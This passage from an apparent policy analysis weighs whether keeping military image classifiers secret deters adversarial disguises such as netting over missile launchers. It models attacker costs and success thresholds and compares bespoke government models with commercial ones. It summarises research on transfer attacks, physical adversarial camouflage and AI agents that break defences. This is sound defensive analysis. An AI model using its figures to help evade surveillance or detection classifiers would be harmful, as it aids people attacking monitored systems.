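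They also argue that randomness isn't what makes such defences robust. In tests with white-box access, two of three defences performed about as well with fixed noise as with random noise. The third, DiffPure, adds noise to a picture and then cleans it up with an image-generating model. It labelled 88% of attacked images correctly with random noise but only 67% with a single fixed pattern. Alternating among three patterns brought it back to 88%, so DiffPure needed only a little variation.

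The attacker in this argument needs only one malicious file to get through, but the launcher's owner has to keep it hidden on every satellite pass, so each additional pass helps the agency. If the agency picks a model at random for each pass, a disguise that deceives 90% of the models has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of surviving ten passes.

But an agency that owns ten models could run all ten on the first image instead of waiting for ten passes. Random selection is mainly useful when the agency lacks the computing power to run them all. Even then, a single well-hardened model may be better, as it was in the PubDef experiment.

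### Building a key into the model

Keyed models are meant to give a classifier the small, replaceable secret that Kerckhoffs's principle calls for. In *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018) use a key to shuffle the pixels of every image before it reaches the network. Their adversary knows the architecture and the training data and can see the model's outputs, but doesn't know the shuffled order. They report that the method worked against two standard attacks on small images of digits and clothing.

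Shuffling images with a random key protects a model only if each application has its own key, which nobody reuses, and the adversary never sees a shuffled image, which would easily reveal the key. The network also learns from images shuffled in one order, so changing the key means retraining it. Shuffling may also reduce accuracy, as Zhang and colleagues at RAND found when they tried it.

Shumailov, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Sitatapatra*, put the key inside the network. The key sets a mathematical limit on the network's internal values, and the network is trained to stay within it on ordinary images. The system flags any image that pushes the values past the limit. A second part of the key scales the internal signals differently in each network, to make their gradients differ. The defence added less than 8% to the computing needed to classify an image.

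Shumailov and colleagues report that their system detected more than 95% of adversarial examples on a CIFAR-10 network, but their detailed results show that it did so only for some attacks. It caught large alterations well, but when an attack changed pixels by up to about 13 steps out of 255, the target labelled only 44.7% of the altered images correctly and the alarm caught fewer than 1% of them. An adversary could aim for alterations of about that size, which are big enough to transfer but rarely set off the alarm.

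Unlike with cipher keys, a nearly correct guess could also help an attacker. When two keys differed in a single coefficient, attacks built on one network worked almost as well on the other, but not the other way round. There are therefore far fewer useful keys than possible ones. An adversary with query access can still build an attack on a particular keyed network, although Shumailov and colleagues expect it to fail on networks with other keys.

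An agency might still value two features of their system. A vendor could sell the same design to many customers but give each a different key, so that someone who bought the ordinary version couldn't test attacks on an exact copy of the agency's. Adversarial examples also carry traces of the network that produced them. Shumailov and colleagues identified the source network with about 90% precision for one simple attack when the keys were sufficiently different. An agency that intercepted an adversarial example might therefore be able to tell which copy of its model had leaked.

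Later work gives mixed support for keys. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) tested its own method against adversaries who guessed keys or trained a surrogate with a key of their own, and reported that the method withstood these attacks. In *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations* (2022), Rusu, Calian and colleagues designed an attack specifically for keyed defences and used it to defeat an existing defence. Their own keyed method hindered this attack and several others on CIFAR-10. A vendor of a keyed model should therefore show how it performs against attacks designed for keys as well as standard ones.

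### What helps against a single rehearsed attempt

Most of these systems defend against an adversary who sends queries, but the launcher's owner can't send any. Suppose a disguise developed on public models has a 60% chance of deceiving any one classifier the agency might use. If the agency replaces its classifier with a similar one the day before the launcher appears, the chance is still 60%, because the adversary had learned nothing from the old classifier.

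Regular rotation helps if the weights have leaked, even when the agency never notices the theft, because after the next replacement the stolen copy no longer exactly matches the model in use.

Rotation is also more useful when one disguise has to last for months, during which the agency may use several models. If the models' mistakes are unrelated, a disguise with a 60% chance of deceiving each model has a 7.8% chance (0.6⁵) of deceiving all of five models.

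Now suppose that the models are related. Let 40% of disguises exploit a weakness that every model shares, and let the other 60% have an independent one-in-three chance against each model. The chance against a single model is the same as before:

40% + 60% × ⅓ = 60%.

But the chance against all five is

40% + 60% × (⅓)⁵ ≈ 40.2%.

| Number of models the disguise must deceive | Unrelated models | Related models |
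|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 36% | 46.7% |
| 5 | 7.8% | 40.2% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 40.0% |

The related models in this example are realistic, because a disguise that deceives one of them deceives a second 78% of the time, close to the 79% that Amich and colleagues found between pools on CIFAR-10. Related models beyond the first two or three add almost no protection. Adding one unrelated model to a pair of related ones would reduce the adversary's chance of success from 46.7% to 28%.

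The same figures apply if the agency runs all the models at once and flags an image whenever any of them detects a launcher. Rashid and Such tested this rule, which they call veto voting, and found it among the hardest defences to deceive, but it produced many more false alarms than most of the others. If five unrelated models each flag 1% of empty images, together they flag 4.9%.

A majority vote causes fewer false alarms, but it can help the adversary. If a disguise has a 60% chance of deceiving each of five unrelated models, it deceives at least three 68% of the time, so the vote does worse than a single model. Majority voting worked for Song and colleagues because their attacks deceived only a small minority of the models.

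### Examining old images again

Once a satellite has photographed a disguised launcher, the adversary can't change the image. If the agency keeps its images and runs each new classifier on them, the disguise has to deceive models that didn't exist when the adversary chose it. The adversary can't test a disguise against future models, so it can only choose one that deceives many different current models and hope that later ones share the weakness.

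Later models may well share the same weakness. A new classifier that the agency fine-tunes from the same base, on the same labels, counts as a related model in the table. Newer models aren't reliably harder to deceive, since recent attacks on commercial models worked better against some new versions than against the ones they replaced. The agency would gain more from using a model with a different base or different training data, or from comparing the photograph with a stored radar image of the same place. If the netting left no trace of the launcher in the photograph, no later model can detect it there.

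Finding a launcher months late doesn't help anyone track it at the time, so late discovery is little threat to a crew that needs to hide only for an afternoon. It matters more to a state that wants to conceal how many launchers it has or where it keeps them. It also gives the agency a real example of the adversary's disguise, which the agency can use to train the next classifier and to search the rest of the archive.

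The agency would need to check only the images that the new model flags and the old one didn't. Many of these differences will come from ordinary mistakes by one model or the other, so it makes sense to start with places where analysts already have another reason to suspect a launcher.

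## What a lower success rate costs the adversary

Secret weights, private data and varied models can all lower the chance that a rehearsed deception works, but an adversary with little to lose by trying may not care. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues write in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022) that the purpose of security is to raise the attacker's costs, either by requiring more resources or by making failure more serious. Yet 27% of the 88 papers on attacks and defences that they reviewed didn't mention costs.

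### A single attempt

Suppose the launcher's owner is deciding whether to use a disguise once. Let *p* be the chance that it works, *F* the cost of preparing it (surrogates, engineers, trials), *c* the cost of using it, and *V* the value of success. Let *L* be the loss if the disguise fails and the agency notices, and assume for now that the agency notices every failure. Compared with not trying, the owner's expected gain is

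*pV* − (1 − *p*)*L* − *c* − *F*.

The attempt is worthwhile if this is above zero, which means that *p* has to exceed

*p*\* = (*c* + *F* + *L*) / (*V* + *L*).

With the invented figures *V* = 100, *L* = 50, *F* = 10 and *c* = 5, the threshold is 65/150, or about 43%. The owner gains 25 on average from a disguise that works 60% of the time and loses 35 on average from one that works 20% of the time.

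The threshold depends heavily on *L*. If *L* were 0, the threshold would be 15%, and the owner would go ahead even with the 20% disguise. If *L* were 300, it would be 79%, and even the 60% disguise would not be worth using. *L* could plausibly be that large for a state, because finding one launcher under a strange pattern of netting may lead the agency to every other launcher under the same netting. Zhang and colleagues argue that an adversarial attack works only once if the defender discovers it, since a model is easy to retrain against a specific example. If the agency notices only some failures, *L* should be multiplied by that share, which lowers the threshold.

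Once the owner has built the disguise, *F* is already spent, so the threshold falls to (*c* + *L*)/(*V* + *L*), or 37% here. An agency that wants its secrecy to deter an adversary would therefore do better to let the adversary know about the secrecy before the engineers start work.

### Repeated attempts

An adversary who can keep trying will care more about the cost of each success. If every attempt has the same independent chance *p*, a success takes 1/*p* attempts on average, of which (1 − *p*)/*p* fail. Leaving out *F*, which the adversary pays only once, the expected cost per success is

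*c*/*p* + *L*(1 − *p*)/*p*.

Suppose *p* falls from 0.6 to 0.2. The first term triples, from 1.67*c* to 5*c*, and the second grows sixfold, from 0.67*L* to 4*L*. With the figures above, the cost of a success rises from 41.7 to 225, which is more than the success is worth.

A much smaller fall can also hurt an adversary who fears failure. Zhang and colleagues attacked a simple CIFAR-10 classifier that was 73% accurate. Its accuracy fell by 65 percentage points when the attacker had the weights, and by 55 when the attacker had neither the training data nor the right architecture. The attack therefore deceived roughly 89% of the images that the classifier had originally got right in the first case, and 75% in the second. The number of attempts per success rises by only 18%, but the number of failures per success rises from 0.12 to 0.33. (The classifier was small and the attack basic, so the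 ratios are more useful than the percentages.)

The number of attempts can be a poor guide to the time and effort they take. Apruzzese and colleagues studied a 2021 competition in which teams altered ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors. Four teams succeeded completely. The winners, a team of two, used only 320 queries but finished on the last of the 42 days. One person working alone used 608 queries and finished on day 12. The fourth-placed team used 9,982 queries, but it had automated them, so they probably took little human effort. An adversary who automates attempts might be able to make three times as many just by leaving a computer on overnight.

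### Attempts against the same model

The formula for repeated attempts assumes that the attempts are independent. This is usually wrong when they are all made against the same model, because a model often gives the same answer for similar images of the same disguise.

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) used public models to design stickers that would hide stop signs and speed limit signs, then tested them on four commercial car models whose software was secret. Of 30 combinations of sign, attack, public model and car, 28 never worked and two worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that had introduced the attacks.

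At a success rate of 6.67%, the formula gives an expected 15 attempts per success, but the actual number depends on which combination the adversary has. An adversary with one of the two good combinations would succeed on the first attempt, and an adversary with any other would keep failing. A second attempt is useful only if the adversary changes the disguise, the target changes, or the light and angle differ enough to matter. The defender can also learn from the first failure and make the second attempt harder.

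Dependence between attempts hurts an adversary who needs only one success, but it helps one who needs an unbroken run of successes, like the launcher's owner. Zhang and colleagues calculated that a disguise that worked on 99% of video frames would fail once every 3.3 seconds at 30 frames a second. They note in a footnote that this assumes uncorrelated errors. But consecutive frames are nearly identical, so a disguise that fools the model on one will probably fool it on the next, and the vehicle might stay hidden for much longer than 3.3 seconds.

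Once the cars had detected a sign, they remembered it until they had passed it, so a sticker had to hide the sign at every moment when the car might detect it. When Wang and colleagues accounted for this memory, some attacks with success rates of roughly 50% to 90% by the usual measure dropped to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model. An agency that records where it last saw each launcher gets some of the same benefit.

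### How large a fall matters

A fall in *p* changes the adversary's decision only if it takes *p* below the threshold or makes another method more attractive. With the threshold at 43%, a fall from 95% to 60% leaves the launcher's owner worse off but still willing to try, while a fall from 45% to 40% deters the owner. The agency still finds more launchers after the first fall, even though it hasn't deterred the owner.

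By this standard, hiding only the weights is often not enough. The recent attack on commercial models worked two-thirds of the time, well above 43%. Private data from an unusual sensor has reduced the success rate to nearly zero, but only in some cases.

Physical conditions also lower *p*, whether or not the model is secret. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) designed printed patterns with complete knowledge of a detector and photographed cars from about 40 and 60 metres up. In digital tests, strips around the car reduced the detector's confidence by 85.5%, compared with 72.6% for a pattern on the roof. Outdoors, the roof pattern did better. On a side street, it left the detector with 20% to 34% of its usual confidence, compared with 43% to 75% for the strips. In a car park, the roof pattern left between 21% in shade and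 75% in sun. These figures measure confidence, not *p*, but they suggest how much field results can vary.

Other recent trials had mixed results. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports success rates of 66% to 73% against three groups of models, about 10% lower than in simulation, but the target was a 1:18 scale model. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) found that fog, rain and extreme light weakened its camouflage, and that distance could too. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) tested camouflage meant to make a driving system misjudge a vehicle's position. Camouflage designed for one detector mostly failed on others, where at best it moved the vehicle's apparent position by 13 centimetres in the final frame.

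These losses make secrecy more useful in some cases and redundant in others. Suppose a disguise works 90% of the time in digital tests, and secrecy removes a quarter of its successes. The success rate falls to 67.5%, which is still above the threshold. If weather and distance have already halved the rate to 45%, secrecy lowers it to about 34%, and the owner gives up. But if field conditions alone had lowered it to 10%, the owner would have given up anyway.

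### What AI does to the cost of preparation

AI is probably making *F* smaller. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, March 2025) tested whether AI agents could break published defences against adversarial examples. One agent broke 75% of the defences that teachers had rewritten as clean exercises, but only 13% of those in researchers' original code. The best agent on the original code broke 21%. A year later, *Claudini* (2026) described agents that devised new attack algorithms for language models and outperformed more than 30 existing ones. *ARMOR* (2026) uses agents to plan, criticise and revise altered images on two surrogate models before trying them on an unseen model. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) used an image-editing model to design vehicle camouflage that also worked against unseen detectors, though the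 researchers tested it physically only by projecting the patterns onto small model vehicles and photographing them with a phone.

None of this gives a price for a surrogate trained on military imagery, but the formula suggests who would benefit from a lower price. If *F* falls from 10 to 1, the launcher owner's threshold falls only from 43% to 37%, because most of it comes from the loss after a failure. For an adversary with the same costs but no loss after a failure, it falls from 15% to 6%. Cheaper preparation may also raise *p*, since the owner can afford to test each disguise on more surrogates. It doesn't change the price of netting or what happens to the crew if the netting fails.

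### Uncertainty as a deterrent

Secrecy can make *p* harder to estimate without making it lower. Suppose a state disguises 50 launchers and needs at least 20 to stay hidden. If it knows that each disguise has an independent 60% chance of working, it can expect about 30 launchers to stay hidden, and it will almost certainly get its 20. Now suppose it doesn't know the agency's model and thinks the success rate is equally likely to be 20% or 100%. The average is still 60%, but the state now sees a 50% chance that only about ten launchers will stay hidden, which is too few for its plan.

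This kind of uncertainty is realistic because all 50 launchers face the same hidden model. It should deter a state that needs assurance. An adversary that cares only about its expected gain will ignore it, since that gain depends only on the average value of *p*. Uncertainty can even encourage a state willing to gamble. If the state needed 40 launchers to stay hidden, it would have less than a 1% chance of success at a known rate of 60%, but a 50% chance at the uncertain rate.

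Richards and colleagues considered a cautious adversary that needs a minimum success rate. Their modified attack provides a lower bound on that rate, so the deterrent depends on how far the adversary trusts the estimate. It has reason to be wary, because published success rates can be wrong in either direction. One attack that deceived a commercial car every time in tests by Wang and colleagues had a transfer success rate below 20% in its original paper, while most of the other attacks did far worse than their papers suggested.

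### One major deception or many cheap attempts

Compare the state with an armed group that posts recruitment pictures every day and wants an agency's classifier to pass over them. A blocked or flagged picture costs the group almost nothing, because it can open another account. All the figures below are invented, and they leave out preparation:

| | State hiding a launcher | Group posting pictures |
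|---|---|---|
| Value of a success | 100 | 50 |
| Cost of an attempt | 5 | 1 |
| Loss from a noticed failure | 50 | 0 |
| Threshold | 37% | 2% |
| Cost per success when *p* is 60% | 41.7 | 1.7 |
| Cost per success when *p* is 20% | 225 | 5 |

The fall from 60% to 20% stops the state but not the group, which pays three times as much for each success and still makes a large profit. To stop the group by secrecy alone, the agency would have to get *p* below 2%, and few of the measured defences come near that. Uncertainty doesn't trouble the group much either, because if it can see which pictures get through, it can try several kinds and keep the ones that work.

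A lower success rate can still hurt the group indirectly, by forcing it to post more. Apruzzese and colleagues describe how Facebook looks for automated behaviour, fake accounts and unusual activity before it relies on classifiers that judge the content. A single spam post earns so little that professional spammers have to post in bulk, which makes them easier to detect. An agency that watches accounts as well as pictures could catch the group in the same way, and each failed attempt would then add to the group's risk of being caught.

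The state, by contrast, can't spread its risk over thousands of attempts. It can pay for extensive preparation, though Apruzzese and colleagues point out that even states have limited resources. An agency worried about a state should therefore put some effort into raising *L*, for instance by making sure it can quickly search for other disguised launchers once it finds one.

### Cheaper ways to deceive

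All of this assumes that the adversary's choice is between a crafted disguise and nothing. It usually has other options, and this is the most serious reason to doubt that secrecy costs it much. Let *A* be the expected gain from its best alternative, such as ordinary camouflage. It will now give up the crafted disguise when *p* falls below

(*c* + *F* + *L* + *A*) / (*V* + *L*).

In the first example, the crafted disguise gained the owner 25 when *p* was 60%. If ordinary camouflage would gain it 22, the threshold rises from 43% to 58%, so a smaller drop in *p* is enough for secrecy to make the owner switch. But the owner gives up only 3 by switching, and it can't lose more than that however low the agency pushes *p*. If ordinary camouflage would gain it 25 or more, the owner never needed the crafted disguise and loses nothing from secrecy.

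The record of real attacks suggests that *A* is often high. Apruzzese and colleagues found that the most common trick on the 100 evasive phishing pages, used on 25 of them, was to change the style of the company's name. They thought such methods were unlikely to have come from gradient calculations. They also searched a database of more than 1,600 reported AI failures and got two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cited them for the lack of concrete evidence that a real attacker had used gradients to evade intrusion detection.

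This evidence is limited, however, because the phishing pages came from cases that the detector had marked as uncertain. A very good adversarial example would have made the detector confident that the page was harmless, so nobody would have sent it to an analyst. Apruzzese and colleagues also admit that they can't prove how anyone made a particular page. The behavior of criminals with plenty of easy targets may also be a poor guide to that of a state trying to deceive one well-defended agency.

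Crafted attacks can work on real products. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) found that, in 90% of cases, changing 13 bytes of a malicious file was enough to deceive a file-type model that Gmail uses and Google has made public. The paper also suggests that an attacker who didn't want to compute gradients could make random changes and keep the best ones. So even if real attackers don't compute gradients, they may still have a use for a copy of the model.

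The best evidence on military substitutes for crafted attacks comes from Zhang and colleagues, who compared a crafted attack on voice recordings with some crude ones. A system for identifying speakers was right 82% of the time on unaltered Mandarin recordings. Its accuracy fell to 70% under the crafted attack, 56% with added static, and 32% with a lower sampling rate. The comparison is a little unfair to the crafted attack, which was designed to fool a system that transcribes speech. But the crafted attack also stopped working when the researchers sent it over the air, and the crude methods need no knowledge of the model.

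*Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders* (2025) compared several vehicle camouflages in digital tests and found that two earlier crafted designs did worse than random textures against certain detectors. For radar, Zhang and colleagues remark that an adversary who can transmit false signals has no reason to use noise that fools only AI when it could fool human analysts too. An inflatable launcher or a forged order that would convince a person works whatever model the agency uses, as thick netting does.

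A secret model might also push the adversary towards theft. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) describes cyber attacks on AI systems as often more practical than adversarial examples, provided the attacker can gain access. For a state with good hackers, *A* may therefore include the value of stealing the weights or tampering with the results.

The adversary's substitutes for the crafted method also have drawbacks, and the worse these are, the more a defender gains by blocking that method. The crude changes to the voice recordings were easier to detect than the crafted one, and too much static would stop the intended listener from understanding the message. When Zhang and colleagues simulated metal reflectors on vehicles in radar images, a detector's score fell from 57 to 32 out of 100, but retraining raised it to 56. Even without retraining,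 an analyst would have known from the bright reflections where to look. Hiding a launcher in a tunnel protects it from every classifier, but only until it has to come out to fire.

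## When a bespoke government model is worth its price

Secrecy also has drawbacks for the agency. A government that has a bespoke model trained from scratch must pay the whole cost itself, and the model may be less accurate than a commercial one that a large company keeps improving.

A government can buy two very different kinds of bespoke model. One is a narrow classifier, such as a network that detects launchers in images from a single radar satellite. It is small enough to train cheaply, and the agency may own most of the world's relevant images. The other is a general language or vision model, which can summarise captured documents or answer questions about any photograph. Training one is extremely expensive, and a better commercial model will probably appear soon afterwards.

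### What governments buy and what they build

The US military has largely switched from building general models to buying them. When the second Trump administration began, about 80,000 people at the Pentagon used generative AI, on what the research official James Mazol called "homebrew, bespoke models" from the Air Force's laboratory and elsewhere. Harper (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* that by September 2026, 1.7 million of the Pentagon's 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil, a portal to commercial models that opened in December 2025. A day later, Graham (2026) reported a higher figure in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*.

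The Pentagon's generative AI portal offers Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok for sensitive but unclassified work (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). Much of this work is planning, logistics and administration, so the portal's popularity is weak evidence of how well commercial models analyse intelligence.

Commercial models are also moving onto classified networks. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to add AI to those networks with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon Web Services (Washington Technology, *Pentagon makes agreements with 8 companies to add AI to classified networks*, 2026). *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude had already reached them through a 2024 deal with Palantir and Amazon. In 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, models adapted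 for US national security agencies. The CIA's Osiris tool, which by 2024 was summarising public material for thousands of analysts, also relied on commercial models.

In March 2026 *MIT Technology Review* reported that the Pentagon wanted AI companies to train military versions of their models on classified data. According to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*, the training would take place in a secure data centre and the Pentagon would own the data. The Decoder reported that models had until then been able to read classified data but not learn from it, and that the Pentagon intended to run tests with unclassified data first. Because the military versions would be adapted from commercial models, they would probably inherit many of the same weaknesses.

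*The Guardian* reported in March 2025 that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, was training a language model on a vast collection of intercepted Palestinian communications. Commercial developers mostly lack this kind of data, which includes private conversations in local dialects.

Governments have a longer record of commissioning narrow models. NGA's part of Maven detects and identifies objects in imagery and video, and has produced millions of labels, according to the agency's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. But NGA's deputy director, Brett Markham, said in May 2026 that the agency increasingly bought data and analytics from companies instead of developing systems in house, according to ExecutiveGov. An agency can keep such a purchase secret, but the vendor may sell much the same model to other customers.

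### How much capability a bespoke model gives up

The capability penalty is the clean accuracy that an agency loses by choosing a bespoke model over the best alternative. In a well-known example from 2023, the financial company Bloomberg trained a language model with 50 billion weights, partly on financial documents its analysts had collected over forty years. *BloombergGPT* (2023) argued that general models couldn't replace specialised ones, and reported that the model did far better on financial tasks than the existing models it was compared with.

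Those existing models did not include GPT-4. A few months later, Li, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, made that comparison, and added small models trained for each task. The last row of the table gives the percentage of correct answers. The others give F1 scores out of 100, which combine how many of the right items a model finds with how many of its answers are right:

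| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Small model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the mood of financial news | 51 | 86 | 84 |
| Judging the mood of news and microblogs | 75.1 | 88.1 | 87.1 |
| Classifying headlines | 82.2 | 86.0 | 95.4 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 60.8 | 56.7 | 82.7 |
| Answering linked questions about financial reports | 43.4 | 76.5 | 61.2 |

GPT-4 beat Bloomberg's model on four of the five tasks without any special training in finance, possibly because it was larger. Training on forty years of private documents evidently wasn't enough to keep a large specialised model ahead. The small models did much better, and they comfortably beat both large models on the tasks involving headlines and names.

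Small models can also fail badly outside the data they learned from. The name-finding method scored 82.7 after training on similar financial agreements, but 17.2 after training on general text. A launcher classifier might do as badly on images from a new satellite if the agency didn't retrain it.

These language models are long out of date, but recent studies of overhead imagery show a similar pattern. *Multimodal Large Language Models for Remote Sensing Image Understanding* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared general models with ones specialised for aerial and satellite images. Without extra training, the general models matched or beat the specialised ones on several tasks. The specialised models remained competitive at locating an object from a description and at answering questions about high-resolution images.

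A good general model can beat older specialised models even at locating objects. *RSGround-R1* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL, a general model, did better than several models specialised for overhead images, including GeoChat and SkySenseGPT. The paper's own model, which had further training for the task, did best.

Part of this penalty comes from age rather than specialisation, because many specialised models are adaptations of older general ones. GeoChat, for example, is built on LLaVA-1.5, which Qwen2.5-VL also beat. An agency that adapts a good commercial model today and does not update it for three years can expect newer general models to outperform it too.

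Developers who start from a newer model, or have far more data, can still gain from specialising. *More with Less* (2026) took a strong general model and trained it further on many overhead-imagery tasks, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. The resulting model competed with or surpassed specialised models, and it improved as the researchers added data and more varied tasks. This supports adapting a commercial or open model rather than building one from scratch.

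*Remote Sensing Vision-Language Models for Zero-Shot Multi-Retrieval* (2026) describes a Google Research model trained on more than 200 million examples. It substantially outperformed earlier models at finding all the images in an archive that match a query, which is close to what an agency does when it searches for launchers. An agency with its own satellites might have that many images, but few would come with the text descriptions this kind of model needs for training.

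An agency can't determine its own penalty from these studies. General models may have been trained on some of the public test images, a problem that Ma and colleagues also raise, but they can't have been trained on the agency's classified ones. The agency therefore has to compare the candidates on its own labelled images. It should include places and seasons missing from the bespoke model's training data, because a narrow model is most likely to fail there.

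### Training and upkeep

For a narrow classifier, the labels usually cost more than the computing. NGA says its Sequoia contract, which pays people to label images and other data, has a ceiling of $708 million over up to seven years. That is about $101 million a year if the agency spends all of it over the full seven years. The contract covers many programmes, so a single launcher classifier would need only a small share, especially if it can learn from as few examples as Marcum and colleagues' missile-site detector did.

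The agency can't avoid all of this expense by buying a model. It also needs labelled images to adapt a commercial model and to test any model it buys. Only the extra labels that a bespoke model requires count towards its price.

Labels also become outdated as adversaries introduce new vehicles and satellites carry new sensors. NGA expects the amount of data it handles to as much as triple over the next five to ten years. "Structured observations don't come cheaply," its then director, Frank Whitworth, said in Via Satellite's *NGA Embraces AI to Help Manage Increase in Data* (2025). (A structured observation is an analyst's record of what is in an image, in a standard form that a computer can use.)

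A general model costs far more. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of training the largest models had been growing 2.4-fold a year, and that the largest would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. An agency could train a smaller general model, but the capability penalty would be larger.

Classified training is harder still. In AFCEA's *Building a Specialized GPT*, Brandon Stackpole, an Army programme manager who strongly favours specialised models, says developers have to train the model in secure, expensive computing centres with no internet connection. Analysts with security clearances, whose time the model is supposed to save, then correct and rank its answers.

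The commercial alternative keeps getting cheaper. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. In the less than 18 months after January 2025, the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents. If a bespoke general model costs $1 million a year to run, at Epoch's rate a commercial model could match it for about $77,000 after one year and $6,000 after two.

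Those prices are for using models, not for training them, and they may fall more slowly on classified networks. The same progress should make the agency's next bespoke model cheaper, but a government that takes three years to approve, train and test a model would struggle to benefit.

Commercial customers also get better models without training them. In April 2026 Google's newest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, became available on GenAI.mil, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026). An agency still has to test each new version before relying on it, which is a real expense. NGA has started a pilot to standardise how it assesses the reliability of image-recognition models.

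Small models cost less to run, whoever makes them. Harper reported that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, warned in September 2026 that the department didn't have enough computing capacity and said its models should be the right size for their jobs. A narrow classifier can process a million images with a small fraction of the computing a general model would need. An agency might well choose one for the launcher problem even if secrecy had no value.

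### A break-even calculation

Suppose, with invented figures, that an agency's model examines a million items a year and that a bespoke version would be 2 percentage points less accurate on ordinary ones. The bespoke version would make 20,000 extra errors a year. If adversaries attempt 100 deceptions a year and secrecy cuts their success rate from 60% to 30%, secrecy would prevent 30 deceptions a year.

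Let *h* be the harm from an ordinary error and *H* the harm from a successful deception. Leaving money aside, the bespoke model is worth having if 30*H* is greater than 20,000*h*, so each deception has to do at least 667 times as much harm as an ordinary error. More generally, the break-even ratio is

*H*/*h* = *Nd* / *M*(*s*₀ − *s*₁),

where *N* is the number of ordinary items, *d* is the capability penalty, *M* is the number of attempted deceptions, and *s*₀ and *s*₁ are their success rates against the commercial and bespoke models. Changing one input at a time gives very different answers:

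| Change from the first example | Extra errors | Deceptions prevented | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20,000 | 30 | 667 |
| Penalty of 0.1 points instead of 2 | 1,000 | 30 | 33 |
| Secrecy cuts success only to 55% | 20,000 | 5 | 4,000 |
| Secrecy cuts success to 5% | 20,000 | 55 | 364 |
| 10,000 attempts a year | 20,000 | 3,000 | 7 |
| 10,000 ordinary items a year | 200 | 30 | 7 |
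| Bespoke model 1 point more accurate | 10,000 fewer | 30 | None |

Near-perfect secrecy, which cuts the success rate to 5%, reduces the ratio by less than half, while nearly eliminating the capability penalty divides it by 20. An agency that wants a bespoke model should therefore worry about its accuracy before its secrecy. If the bespoke model is more accurate, as a radar classifier trained on plenty of private data may be, the agency gets secrecy without giving up accuracy.

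The penalty is also likely to grow. If a bespoke model starts level with the commercial one and falls 1 point further behind each year, the break-even ratio is 333 after one year, 667 after two and 1,000 after three.

Secrecy looks better in the table when there are many attempts, but attempts are usually numerous because each one is cheap and does little harm. A group that posts 10,000 recruitment pictures a year may gain so little from each that even a ratio of 7 is too high.

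### Errors that matter as much as a deception

A ratio of 667 is plausible because most of the million items will be fields, roads and ordinary lorries. An error on one of these might waste a few minutes of an analyst's time, and overlooking a hidden launcher could easily be 667 times worse.

However, some of the extra errors will be missed launchers that nobody disguised. Suppose 3,000 of the million images show an undisguised launcher, and that missing one is as harmful as missing a disguised one. If the bespoke model is also 2 percentage points worse on these images, it will miss 60 more of them. That is twice the 30 launchers that secrecy helps the agency find, so the agency is worse off with the bespoke model even if all its other errors are harmless.

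The two effects balance when there are 1,500 undisguised launchers, or 15 for each attempted deception:

(*s*₀ − *s*₁)/*d* = 0.30/0.02 = 15.

This comparison is more useful than the ratio of 667 because it doesn't require putting a value on a launcher. It favours a bespoke model when the adversary disguises nearly everything it owns, and a commercial one when the adversary rarely disguises anything.

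The agency has to measure *d* on launchers for this to work. In the example, a model that never reported a launcher would be 99.7% accurate overall, because only 0.3% of the images contain one.

The estimate of 30 prevented deceptions is also generous to secrecy. Some adversaries will switch to ordinary camouflage, and the weights may leak. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the adversary has them, and that deceptions then succeed 90% of the time. The average success rate against the bespoke model becomes

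0.75 × 30% + 0.25 × 90% = 45%.

Secrecy now prevents only 15 deceptions a year, which doubles the break-even ratio to 1,333.

### Adding money

If the bespoke model costs an extra *K* a year, each prevented deception has to be worth at least

(*K* + *Ndh*) / *M*(*s*₀ − *s*₁).

Suppose an ordinary error costs $20 of an analyst's time, so 20,000 errors cost $400,000. If a bespoke general model costs an extra $100 million a year, preventing each of the 30 deceptions has to be worth about $3.3 million for the model to break even. For a narrow radar classifier that costs an extra $1 million a year and has no capability penalty, the break-even value is only about $33,000 per deception.

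Locating a mobile launcher could be worth $3.3 million to a country at war. It seems less likely that 30 misleading documents a year would each do that much damage, especially if analysts read the important ones themselves. The general model would have many uses besides detecting deception, but a commercial model could serve most of them, so they add little to the case for training a new one.

### Depending on a vendor

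An agency might want its own model for reasons unrelated to deception. A vendor can raise prices, withdraw a version that analysts rely on, or fall out with the government.

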